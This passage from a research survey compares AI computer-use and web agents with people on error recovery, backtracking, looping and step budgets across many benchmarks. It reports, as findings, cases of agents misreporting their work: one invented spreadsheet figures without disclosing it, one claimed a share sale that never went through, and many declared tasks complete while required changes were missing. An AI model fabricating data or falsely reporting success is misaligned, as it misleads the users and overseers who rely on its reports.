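The states also differ across depths, because a run qualified for depth 25 only if it continued for at least 25 steps after the mistake and the error had not become explicit before the takeover. Of the 2,250 states, 602 were at depth 0 and 231 at depth 25. Those 231 come from failures whose evidence appeared unusually late, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to the screenshot.

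LACUNA tested lost information more directly by removing a number and then restoring it with everything else unchanged. An equivalent test here would resume the same depth-25 state twice, restoring the root-cause screenshot to the history in only one run.

### A hundred more steps

An agent that resumed a run could take up to 100 further steps at every depth, so the poor results after late takeovers can't be explained by agents having fewer steps left. Bu and colleagues' design rules out that explanation less clearly, because their 50-step limit included inherited steps.

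A hundred steps was also more than most repairs needed. Reopening an order history or recounting ten categories takes only a few steps. If agents had noticed their mistakes and known how to fix them, they could usually have finished within the limit.

But an agent that repairs a mistake must still finish the rest of the task. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical joined task takes 85 to 150 steps of efficient work. An agent that resumed from step 3 might therefore have run out of steps even if it had repaired the mistake immediately. This shortage is worst at early takeovers, so it could hide some of the harm done by distance.

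The average run probably ended before the 100-step limit. The researchers assumed 58 steps after each takeover when they estimated computing costs. If that reflects actual use, many agents stopped with steps to spare, as they did in OSWorld 2.0, though a group of runs could still have used all 100.

Time may have been a tighter limit for some agents. The harness limited runs from a clean start to one hour per task. The researchers estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 needed almost 70 minutes for its 58 steps. If the same limit applied to resumed runs, it could have cut this agent off at around step 50, which might explain some of its poor completion rate.

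Hu and colleagues didn't vary the step limit, so their test can't show how many more tasks agents would have completed with 200 steps. The labels on the original failures suggest that the budget was a minor cause. Budget exhaustion accounted for 12.7% of these failures, while planning and perception mistakes accounted for 57.3%. The agent that waited 96 times also ran out of steps, but the researchers classified its failure as a misreading of the screen.

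### Mistakes that agents do fix

CUA-Recovery includes only mistakes that an agent didn't undo in a run it ultimately failed, so its low scores don't mean that agents rarely correct themselves.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in ordinary runs, both successful and unsuccessful. On tasks from the original OSWorld, agents fixed 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without outside help. The median fix came two steps after the error. On a set of web tasks, an agent fixed 66 of 201 errors (32.8%). Two language models found the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

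In one example, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and went back to the airline's site. This kind of mistake is visible on the next screen, unlike a wrong date that a booking form has accepted.

The two studies are consistent if agents are good at fixing mistakes that show up quickly and poor at finding those that don't. The errors remaining in CUA-Recovery's failed runs would then be mostly latent. Quick fixes also take few steps, which helps explain how agents could correct half of their errors while spending less than 7% of their activity in OSWorld 2.0 on recovery and repair.

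However, one fix took 78 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6%.

Agents showed no sign of recognising about a quarter of the errors they fixed (172 of 725). For example, an agent might switch uselessly between two product pages and then choose the right product without mentioning the switching. CUA-Recovery looks for an explicit admission in the agent's reasoning, so it will count some successful corrections as unnoticed errors. This may be one reason 12.2% of the runs it classed as unaware succeeded.

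Fixing only some of the errors seems to have helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to fix, so the 60.0% doesn't measure the effect of fixing them. But if a single remaining error is often enough to fail a task, we would expect the other two figures to be similar, as they are.

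### Training on examples of recovery

ReRail also produced training examples from a separate set of 377 tasks. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, started from a failed run and tried to finish the task with a hint that identified the mistaken step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the observation that contradicted the agent's belief, and a third hint named the affected data. If the base model still failed, a separate teacher model made one attempt with the fullest hint.

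The first continuation that passed the final check became a training example. The researchers removed the hint, so the example shows an agent that inherits a mistake, works out what is wrong and repairs it. They trained the base model on 8,577 such examples, which average 60 steps.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the base model on the same amount of text from successful runs in the same workflows. The first two columns below cover failures by the base model, averaged over the six depths. The last two cover tasks from a clean start.

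| Training | Noticed the error | Completed after takeover | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The control matters because ReRail built the training workflows from MyPCBench tasks, so any training on those workflows might have raised the MyPCBench score by making the applications familiar. Training on successful runs raised the score by 4.6 percentage points, while training on recoveries raised it by 15.3. Recoveries also helped more than successful runs on Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

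Models therefore seem to learn something from recovery examples that they don't learn from ordinary successes. How much of this comes from seeing mistakes repaired is less clear. The teacher model made 3,350 attempts, so some of the examples may come from a stronger model than the one being trained. Unless the successful runs came from a similar mix of models, part of the difference could come from imitating the teacher.

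Bu and colleagues found a similar advantage in a different comparison. They trained a small model on 100,000 examples from human demonstrations, some of which showed people reflecting on their own mistakes. The model completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks when trained without those reflections, 16.1% with them, and 18.8% when they were replaced with reflections on agents' mistakes. People and agents make different mistakes, so examples of people correcting themselves may not help an agent much.

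More reflection wasn't always better. In another comparison, the best mixture had 10% reflection examples, and a mixture with 30% did worse than one with none. The final agent also sometimes wasted part of its budget by reflecting too much. An agent that keeps rechecking correct work can also end up looping.

In CUA-Recovery, training helped least when the model took over late. On the base model's own failures, training roughly doubled the share of errors noticed at depths 20 and 25, to 30.8% and 29.0%, but neither model completed any of those tasks. On Kimi-K3's failures, the trained model completed more tasks than Kimi-K3 immediately after the mistake, 16.6% against 11.6%. The two were level by depth 15, and at depth 20 Kimi-K3 was ahead, with 23.1% against 15.2%.

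## People and agents doing the same office work

Testing the claim that people backtrack where agents keep going requires comparing the two. CUA-Recovery and LACUNA tested only agents, and OSWorld 2.0 reports human completion times but doesn't analyze how people recovered from mistakes. Other studies have recorded people and agents on the same tasks. They clearly show that people complete more of the work, but not that backtracking is the reason.

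### Recording both at work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of people and agents doing office work in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. They gave the same tasks to two commercial agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and to the open-source OpenHands, which ran once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings.

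A recording tool logged people's mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. The raw logs were hard to compare with the agents' because a person types letter by letter, while an agent can enter a whole file in one action. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981, compared with 34 in the average agent recording.

The researchers then turned the actions into workflows. Software split each recording wherever one screenshot differed sharply from the next. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that used the same program for the same purpose, and described the goal of each resulting step. It then matched the steps of one workflow with those of another, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

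At this level, people and agents shared between 75% and 83% of their steps, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and they almost always did the shared steps in the same order. They differed mainly in their tools. People used ordinary interfaces such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including making logos.

The method isn't designed to detect backtracking. If someone reopens the instructions for five seconds while making a slide, the software may include that in a step called "make the slides", so the matching order is poor evidence that nobody returned to an earlier step.

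People averaged a success rate of 84.6%, compared with 47.3% for the agents. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the recordings also show how people and agents dealt with problems.

### Missing information and suspicious results

Wang, Shao and colleagues observed that people, unlike agents, often reopened the instructions while they worked, particularly on long tasks. They suggest that people do this because they forget details and because rereading helps them check what the next step requires before they act on a false assumption. If forgetting is the reason, the habit is a sign of weaker memory. An agent whose harness keeps the instructions in its context window doesn't need to reopen them. The researchers didn't count how often people did this or determine whether it prevented any errors.

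The more proficient workers also checked intermediate results, for example by opening a file to see whether it contained a valid image. Most of the agents made similar checks, so checking didn't clearly distinguish the people from the agents.

The difference was clearer when an agent couldn't read its source material. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. When it couldn't extract them, it made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its reasoning. Another agent struggled to read company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. In both cases the original files were still there, just as the email with the supplier code was still in the inbox.

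The researchers later gave an agent the workflow that people had used for the bills, which was to view them one at a time, extract the data and combine it at the end. The agent then completed the task correctly, which suggests that the earlier failure came at least partly from a poor choice of method. But one human worker also failed, abandoning the task after trying to write a program to read the bills and getting bad results.

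*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring recovery. It labels each recorded action at four levels, from the key or click to the goal, so that pressing Tab six times and pointing with a mouse can count as the same behaviour. The labels matched manual ones for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label. Agents and people were more alike in their methods than in their individual actions, but the agents' recordings contained less correcting, help-seeking and recovery.

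This comparison is the most direct evidence from ordinary desktop work that agents rarely return to earlier steps, but agents may make fewer corrections partly because they mistype less. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of text-based terminal programs, found that deletions made up 8.2% of people's input and 0.9% of an agent's.

### Facts carried between pages

The gap in completion rates was much wider in 2024, when people completed 93.9% of the tasks they attempted in *WorkArena++*, a test of office work in a web browser, and an agent running on GPT-4o completed 2.1%. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) has 682 tasks built on ServiceNow, a platform that many large companies use for internal requests.

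Each workflow comes in two versions. In the easier one, the instruction lists the steps. In the harder one, the instruction is little more than "please complete the following task", and a ticket on the screen gives the details and refers the agent to the company's knowledge base for the rules. The agent has to remember facts from both pages when it fills in later forms. Another 56 tasks, counting both versions, specifically test this kind of memory. When onboarding a new employee, for example, the agent receives the person's details and hardware needs, then uses them on separate pages to create an account, order a laptop and assign it.

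These dependencies are long but mostly not hidden, because the ticket includes instructions on where to look. The 2.1% figure is also weak evidence about memory, because agents of the time still failed many tasks that only required filling in a single form from a list of values. An agent that can't fill in a form may fail whether or not it remembers what to put there.

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between people and agents on harder work. Its 870 tasks involve finding data on websites, analysing it and sometimes posting the result. Six people with data-science experience had up to 30 minutes per task and completed about 90%. An agent called Browser Use completed 13% to 15% with the models available in early 2025, and 22.2% with GPT-5.1.

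The researchers also examined 764 failed runs by various agents:

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misusing information the agent had reached | 40.2% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 28.8% |
| Putting in too little or misplaced effort | 12.6% |
| Repeating something that had already failed | 6.4% |
| Going to the wrong site or dataset | 4.4% |
| Misjudging whether an action had worked | 2.1% |
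| Other | 5.5% |

In one run from the largest group, the agent opened the right document but left out the 12% figure it had been asked to find. Reopening the document would have helped only if the agent had realised that something was missing. In another run, an agent couldn't get the number of an artist's releases from a music database, so it used a total from Wikipedia that counted releases differently. A person who persisted with the database might have got the right answer.

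Hsu and colleagues write that people adapted their strategies, checked intermediate results and recovered from quirks in the websites, but they don't report how often people did these things. In an earlier study, *Unveiling Disparities in Web Task Handling Between Human and Web Agent* (2024), people who thought aloud while using websites also revised their plans and investigated why something had failed. The study compared these people with the designs of existing agents, so it doesn't show how often agents do the same.

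### Counting returns

Tauscher and Greenberg (1997), in *How People Revisit Web Pages*, found that 58% of the page visits they recorded were to pages the person had seen before. But people return for many reasons, such as checking for news, running another search or passing through a page on the way to another, so a high revisit rate is weak evidence of recovery.

The same caution applies to agents. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that search agents were more likely than people to resubmit an earlier query, probably because they got stuck in loops. The human figures came from earlier research on different searches, so the comparison is rough. WebDS counts rereading a page without changing approach as a type of failure. The claim that agents rarely go back conflicts with these repeats, and with the rereading in coding runs, only if it covers every kind of return.

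A useful count of returns to earlier steps has to identify the ones that reopen an earlier line of work. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for people and agents in the same seven machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. They compared 430 human histories with runs by two agents: Codex, which edits a single working directory, and MLEvolve, which develops several branches of a solution. Both agents used the small model GPT-5.4-mini.

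The researchers labelled the techniques in each saved version of the code. They measured how similar two versions were by their overlap, which for sets of labels A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A version counted as a return if its similarity to an earlier, non-adjacent version was at least 0.6 and exceeded its similarity to the version just before it by at least 0.1. Similarity also had to drop below 0.5 in between, which excluded cases where someone only made small changes to the same solution.

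| | Top human competitors | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that could have been returns | 5,838 | 658 | 344 |
| Returns | 531 (9.1%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Histories with at least one return | 32.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Drops in score later recovered | 79.4% | 89.0% | 41.1% |

At the human rate, Codex would have made about 60 returns. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents effectively never return to abandoned approaches.

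The number of versions makes the evidence look more decisive than it is. Codex's single return appeared in 14.3% of its histories, so there were only seven histories. Human returns were concentrated in about a third of histories. If each Codex run had the same one-third chance of containing a return, there would be about a 27% chance that at most one of the seven would contain one. The Codex runs averaged 94 eligible versions, which gave them many chances to return, but seven runs is still a small sample.

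The count of zero returns for MLEvolve may be partly due to the method. The researchers read each branch from start to end as a separate history. If MLEvolve went back to an old version and started a new branch from it, the old version would appear as the immediately preceding one, so the count would miss the return.

Codex also recovered from a larger share of its score drops than the top competitors did, and it did so by adjusting its current solution. Only 56.2% of its recoveries led to a new best score, compared with 95.9% for the top competitors, so returning to older ideas might have helped. But the competitors often worked for weeks, while the agents had twelve hours.

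### Putting the same obstacle in front of both

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested recovery more directly in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including a shop, a mail service and a stockbroker. Each task has a normal version and one with an obstacle, such as a temporary server error, a decoy product or a false message that the site has saved a change. A competent user can always get around the obstacle.

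Six agents that read web pages as text attempted every task. People attempted 140 of them, each twice in a row.

| | Normal site | With obstacle | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |

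On the normal sites, the best agent did nearly as well as people on their first attempts. Agents were far behind people on WorkArena++ in 2024, although the tasks there were different. With the obstacles, the gap between the best agent and people grew to more than 20 points.

When tasks included obstacles that mainly require backtracking from a blocked path, the six agents' pass rates fell by 25.6 to 37.8 points, and the best agent passed only 42.7%. People passed 86.4% of such tasks on the first attempt and all of them on the second, but the human study included only 22 of these tasks.

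This comparison is the best evidence that people recover where agents don't, although agents sometimes try. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares in the worst-performing investment and use the proceeds to buy more of the best. When the first sale returned an error, it switched to a different order form and later tried another type of order. The site then showed the order as pending. The agent reported that it had sold the shares, but no sale had gone through.

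That agent backtracked but didn't check the result, which was a common problem. In 253 of the 289 failures on backtracking obstacles that the researchers could classify, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing.

The 40-action limit explains very few of the six agents' failures, since it ended only 0.87% of their runs. Of 36 failed Claude Opus 4.7 runs that had reached the limit, 28 failed again when repeated with 60 actions and more time.

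The human figures have weaknesses too. The participants were collaborators on the research, so they probably knew that some sites would be obstructed. Different people did the normal and obstructed versions of each task, and their individual pass rates on first attempts at the normal versions ranged from 60% to 89%. When other people repeated a sample of the tasks, their results matched the original participants' success or failure only 68.6% of the time. The 10-point human drop is therefore a rough estimate, but the contrast with the agents is probably too large to be explained by who did which task.

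### Screens, notes and time

People seem better than agents at noticing that an approach has failed and finding another that works, and in machine-learning competitions they return to abandoned approaches more often. But for ordinary office work, the claim that people score higher because they backtrack still rests on success rates and researchers' descriptions of what they saw. It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the person and how much from the working conditions.

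A person can leave an email open beside a form or write a number on paper, but an agent may lose both the email and its own notes when the harness trims its history. Even with the same tools, people seem to keep more records of their work. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared people and agents at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled code. People recorded what they learned in the analysis tool's database, while the best-performing agents didn't edit it and may have relied on their conversation history. Kaggle similarly keeps competitors' earlier saved versions, so they can easily reopen an abandoned approach. Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable record of their earlier work.

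People also had more time to notice mistakes. On tasks that both completed in the freelancer study, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. People can also learn from a failed attempt. In the study with obstacles, their pass rate rose by 8.6 points when they repeated an obstructed task immediately, while the agents started each run with no memory of earlier ones.

People don't reliably go back to earlier steps either. *VisualWebArena* (2024) tested seven college students on 230 web tasks, and they completed 88.7%. One put an item in the shopping cart instead of a wish list. Others searched for a post for five to ten minutes, then gave up and assumed the task was impossible. In many shopping tasks, students chose the cheapest or best-reviewed product without looking through every page of candidates.

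## Web agents that repeat actions until the step limit

In the desktop and browser tests so far, agents that failed usually had steps to spare. But in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 75% to 95% of failed runs, depending on the model, lasted until the step limit. The agents worked on live websites and needed a fact from much earlier in their history. Many of those that reached the limit were repeating one useless action, while others kept trying new things in the wrong place.

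### A second request after a long gap

The researchers started from an existing collection of 543 web tasks and kept the 56 that an agent could still complete. They split each task into two subtasks and left out of the second some information given in the first. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near a particular airport and later for restaurants near "that airport". Only the second request shows that the airport matters again.

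After the first subtask, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the agent's history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each record contained the thought, action, reflection and web address from every step. The researchers left out any record that the second subtask could plausibly refer to. They then moved the browser to the page where the last inserted task had ended, as if the user had been running other errands, and gave the agent the second subtask. The agent succeeded if it passed every checkpoint, such as loading the right product page.

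The first subtask stayed in the history throughout, so these failures don't come from a harness dropping the fact, as in LACUNA. All four models date from the first half of 2025. With no irrelevant history, they completed 40% to 50% of the second subtasks, and success dropped sharply once the researchers added some:

| Model | No irrelevant history | 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.2% | 21.2% |
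| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% | 2.7% |

Inserting history makes the context longer, but it also moves the browser to an unrelated website. With nothing inserted, the agent presumably starts the second subtask where the first one ended. Some of the drop may therefore come from having to navigate back rather than from the length of the history. Moving the browser without adding any history would separate the two effects.

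### How the runs ended

Chung and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. Technical problems account for the small remainder in each row.

| Model | Succeeded | Reached the limit in a loop | Reached the limit without looping | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% |
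| o4-mini | 33.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% |

Between 52% and 77% of all runs reached the step limit. Looping was the main reason for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. When Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 ran out of steps, they were more often searching the wrong part of a website, or the wrong website, without detecting the mistake. The mix of failure types showed no clear trend as the history grew, so a longer history seems to have caused more failures without making loops a larger share of them.

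In most loops, the agent retried the same ineffective action until it reached the step limit, even though it was instructed not to repeat its last action and to use its earlier reflections to break out of loops. It also had a command for going back a page. Occasionally, an agent switched to a different action after a few tries.

These agents needed to return to the website from the first subtask. Depending on the model, they failed in 40% to 72% of runs, and most of the agents that failed continued the last inserted task. For example, when one subtask was to find the park map for Six Flags in Mexico and the last inserted task had been a search for restaurants on Yelp, the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants.

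Agents that returned to the right website still often failed the subtask. Claude 3.7 completed about 48% of the subtasks in which it returned, close to the models' success rates without irrelevant history, so failing to return could explain most of its drop in success. GPT-4.1 completed only a quarter of the subtasks in which it returned. In one run, an agent remembered to search for cruises on Carnival's website but forgot that they should go from Miami to the Bahamas. It ran a general search and declared the task finished.

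These figures are approximate. The breakdown by website gives o4-mini a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 33.9% in the table above, and it includes Llama 4 only up to 75,000 tokens. Agents probably also found their way back more often on easier subtasks.

### Writing a summary before acting

At each step, the agent had to read the page, go through its history, consider its last reflection, choose an action and write it in a fixed format. Chung and colleagues tried splitting up these instructions with a separate call in which the model only summarized the history relevant to the current subtask. The harness added the summary to the context, and the step then continued as before.

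The summary modestly improved the success of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at 150,000 tokens. In one subtask that the researchers compared in detail, the agent without the summary got stuck in a loop while trying to continue an inserted task. With the summary, it picked up where the first subtask had ended.

The summary added no new facts, so the gain probably came from making the relevant ones easier to find. But in a few runs, the agent continued the inserted task even though the summary was relevant to the subtask.

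### Steps beyond what the task needs

To judge whether a run is too long, we have to know how many steps the task needs. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two graduate students worked out a short route a person could take through each of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld, and tested each route. The researchers then compared these routes with published runs by 16 agents. The oldest agents ran on models such as GPT-4V with a limit of 15 steps, and the newest were the leading agents of spring 2025, with limits of 50 or 100.

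The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. This estimate comes from a score that gives each successful run credit equal to

steps needed / steps taken.

An agent that completes a ten-step task in twenty steps scores half a point. Failed runs score zero, so the estimate covers wasted steps only in successful runs. In 2026, Abhyankar and colleagues presented slides giving a higher range, 2.7 to 4.3. But those numbers match Agent S2's success rate divided by scores that also include a penalty for steps used in failed runs, so the higher range doesn't show that agents had become less efficient.

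Steps also get slower as a run goes on. When the researchers timed Agent S2 running on GPT-4.1 in 37 tasks, late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt included the whole history so far. One 50-step run took more than 40 minutes. A loop near the end of a run can therefore waste more time than a loop of the same number of steps near the start.

According to the slides, looping wasted 66% of the steps in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps. That would be at least 33 steps per task, but the slides don't explain how the wasted steps were counted. In their example, an agent that has to open a blue folder correctly notes that it clicked in the wrong place, plans again to open the folder, and clicks on exactly the same point. The agent remembers its goal but needs a better way to locate the folder on the screen.

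Such long failures weren't typical of these agents. The penalty in *OSWorld-Human* makes it possible to estimate how much of the step limit failed runs used. For Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, the penalty averaged 0.26 over all tasks, and 58.6% of the tasks failed:

0.26 / 0.586 ≈ 0.44.

The average failed run therefore used about 22 of the 50 steps. UI-TARS-1.5, which had the highest success rate, used about 38 of its 100 steps in an average failure. The 66% figure applies only to the long tail of failures.

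### Scoring a return on a grid map

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can distinguish a useful return from a loop. An agent moves around a grid map and learns what is on a square only by stepping onto it. Some squares contain tasks with meaningless names such as B4KD. When the agent finds a task, it learns which others must be completed first, but not where they are. If it finds a task too early, it has to complete the missing ones elsewhere and come back. The step budget is three times the number of open squares, and the agent isn't told the budget.

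At every move, the scoring method identifies which squares are useful to visit. If none of the tasks found so far is ready to complete, the agent needs to explore new squares. If the final task is ready, or no new squares remain, it needs to return to a known task. In all other cases, either is acceptable. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful square is an error. It counts as an exploration error when the agent needed to explore, an exploitation error when it needed to return to a known task, and both when either was acceptable.

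This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two useful squares, because each move takes it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a score for the path since the agent last made progress by completing a task or entering a new square:

S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of separate closed loops in the path, e counts every crossing of the same connection after the second, and n counts every visit to the same square after the second. The first two crossings don't add to e, so the agent can enter a dead end and come out again. A move that raises S is an error, even if it brings the agent closer to something useful.

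Suppose three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row. The agent has already seen all three and moves as follows:

| Move | Square | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | |
| 1 | B | 0 | No error |
| 2 | C | 0 | No error |
| 3 | B | 0 | No error |
| 4 | A | 0 | No error |
| 5 | B | 2 | Error |
| 6 | C | 3 | Error |

The first four moves are harmless backtracking, since the agent checks C once and returns. At move 5, it crosses between A and B for the third time and visits B for the third time, which raises S by two. At move 6, it crosses between B and C for the third time. If it had left A in a new direction after move 4, S would have stayed at zero.

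The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the goal in every run. Models with lower rates of exploration errors succeeded much more often (R² = 0.947, with the error rate on a logarithmic scale). The rate of exploitation errors had almost no relation to success (R² = 0.006).

In this test, the weaker models seem to have failed mainly because they didn't search enough new squares. Failing to return to known squares explains little, but that result is partly built into the test. An agent can only fail to use a task it has found, so one that explores poorly can make few exploitation errors and still never reach the goal.

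Agents also had trouble using information they already had. When the harness added an organised summary of the map so far, containing only what the agent had already seen, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Both error rates fell by more than 70%. Each success rate comes from only 27 runs, but the gain is large.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task without a map. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to find the highest value by testing one point at a time. It often settled early on a local peak and spent most of its remaining budget testing points nearby. Each point was different, so a harness that checked only for identical actions would miss the problem.

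### A 59-step detour in OSWorld-Pro

Stronger models from 2026 also have long unproductive stretches. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which agents have to complete in order. Agents had up to 250 steps. A language model judged which subgoal each step served and whether the step made progress.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks. In one run, it got stuck on several subgoals, once for 59 steps, while doing things unrelated to the goal. It still completed every subgoal, so checking only the final result would not have revealed the problem. Those 59 steps would have used more than half of the original OSWorld's 100-step limit.

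That run was unusual for Claude Opus 5. The table shows the average number of steps agents spent on a subgoal, by outcome. Some subgoals were impossible, for example because they required a menu option that didn't exist.

| Agent | Completed | Possible but not completed | Impossible | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 76 |
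| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 109 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 201 |

Claude Opus 5 usually gave up on an impossible subgoal after about ten steps, while MiniMax M3 continued for about 80. MiniMax M3 also often missed what it was trying to click, such as the button that closes a window.

Some of the steps without progress may have been backtracking. The labelling rules count a step only towards the agent's current subgoal or the next one. If an agent making slides for its tenth subgoal reopens a spreadsheet from its third to correct a total, the labels can't record that it went back. Checking earlier work usually doesn't count as progress either, unless it reveals a problem. The figures are therefore better evidence of how long agents took than of whether they returned to earlier steps.

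### Loops and early answers in failed web runs

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people review failures by an agent running on GPT-5.5. It had attempted 165 tasks on imitation websites, with up to 25 steps for each. After every action it updated a written memory of facts, obstacles and next steps, and for most tasks it also had a short guide. Reviewers gave each of the 102 failed runs one main cause:

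| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 |
| Repeating exactly the same action | 7 |
| Repeating similar searches | 3 |
| Moving between pages in a loop | 2 |
| Using all the steps before reaching the right page | 13 |
| Answering without enough evidence | 13 |
| Other | 32 |

The first four rows are forms of looping and account for 43% of the failures. Only two runs fell into the category for going back and forth between pages. Most of the looping was scrolling, often on a page the agent could have left. The written memory didn't prevent the looping, which makes lost information a less likely explanation.

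The reviewers also had a label for agents that complete a task but then fail to stop properly. This problem was the main cause of at most one failure. In one run, the agent found the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport by step 4, then repeatedly tried to finish with commands in an invalid format. But none of the 40 analysable runs that used up their steps had completed the whole task. At their best point, these runs had completed 56% of the requirements on average.

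Some agents stopped too early instead. One agent had to produce a sales report for February, but it entered the dates and finished without running the report.

Training an agent to finish can replace loops with early answers. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a small web agent gave a final answer in 50.7% of tasks before training and 96.0% after. Fully correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3% of tasks, so wrong or incomplete answers rose from 28.7% to 62.7%. The trained agent still got stuck in search loops in some runs, and in others it found the right evidence but put the answer together badly.

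Knowing where to go seems to help with both problems. Gan and colleagues found 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 completed only when it had a guide. On those tasks, the average run fell from 15.0 actions without the guide to 8.9 with it, and runs that reached the limit fell from seven to one. The researchers picked these tasks because the guided runs had succeeded, which exaggerates the difference. Still, a guide can show an agent which page to open next, whereas an agent given ten more steps may only scroll more. Without a guide, the agent completed 58 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25.

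## Telling a search agent how much budget is left

Harnesses often enforce a budget limit without showing the agent how much is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested whether web-search agents do better when they can see their remaining budget. Their results also help answer the harder question of whether a limit caused a failure or only ended a run that was already failing.

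### Thirty searches or a hundred

The main test uses BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent can search the web or open a page, and each tool has its own budget. If the agent sends several queries in one call, each one counts. A run ends when the agent answers or uses up either budget. The standard agent isn't told how much of either budget remains.

| Model | Search budget | Average searches | Runs that reached the limit | Accuracy |
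|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| | 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| | 100 | 14.24 | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| | 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| | 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same number of searches with a budget of 100 as with 30. It usually stopped because it had found an apparent answer or appeared to be stuck. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent follows a rigid strategy whatever its budget.

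The limit of 30 may still have lowered accuracy somewhat, since it rose by about two points with a limit of 50. Results vary by about a point between repeated runs, so part of that gain could be chance. But only 9.2% of the runs reached the limit, so the limit can't explain most of a failure rate of nearly 90%.

Flash reached the limit of 30 far more often. When allowed extra searches, it used about seven more per question, but they raised its accuracy by only one point.

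### What the agent sees

The researchers' Budget Tracker adds a short note after every tool result, giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The opening prompt also explains how to adapt:

| Budget left | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send three to five varied searches at a time and open up to three pages |
| 30–70% | Send two or three precise searches and open one or two pages to fill gaps |
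| 10–30% | Send one search and open at most one page, to check a crucial fact or settle the answer |
| Under 10% | Search or open a page only if essential, and answer "None" if still unsure |

With a budget of 100 per tool, the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Several gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but a small real effect is likely because all nine results improved.

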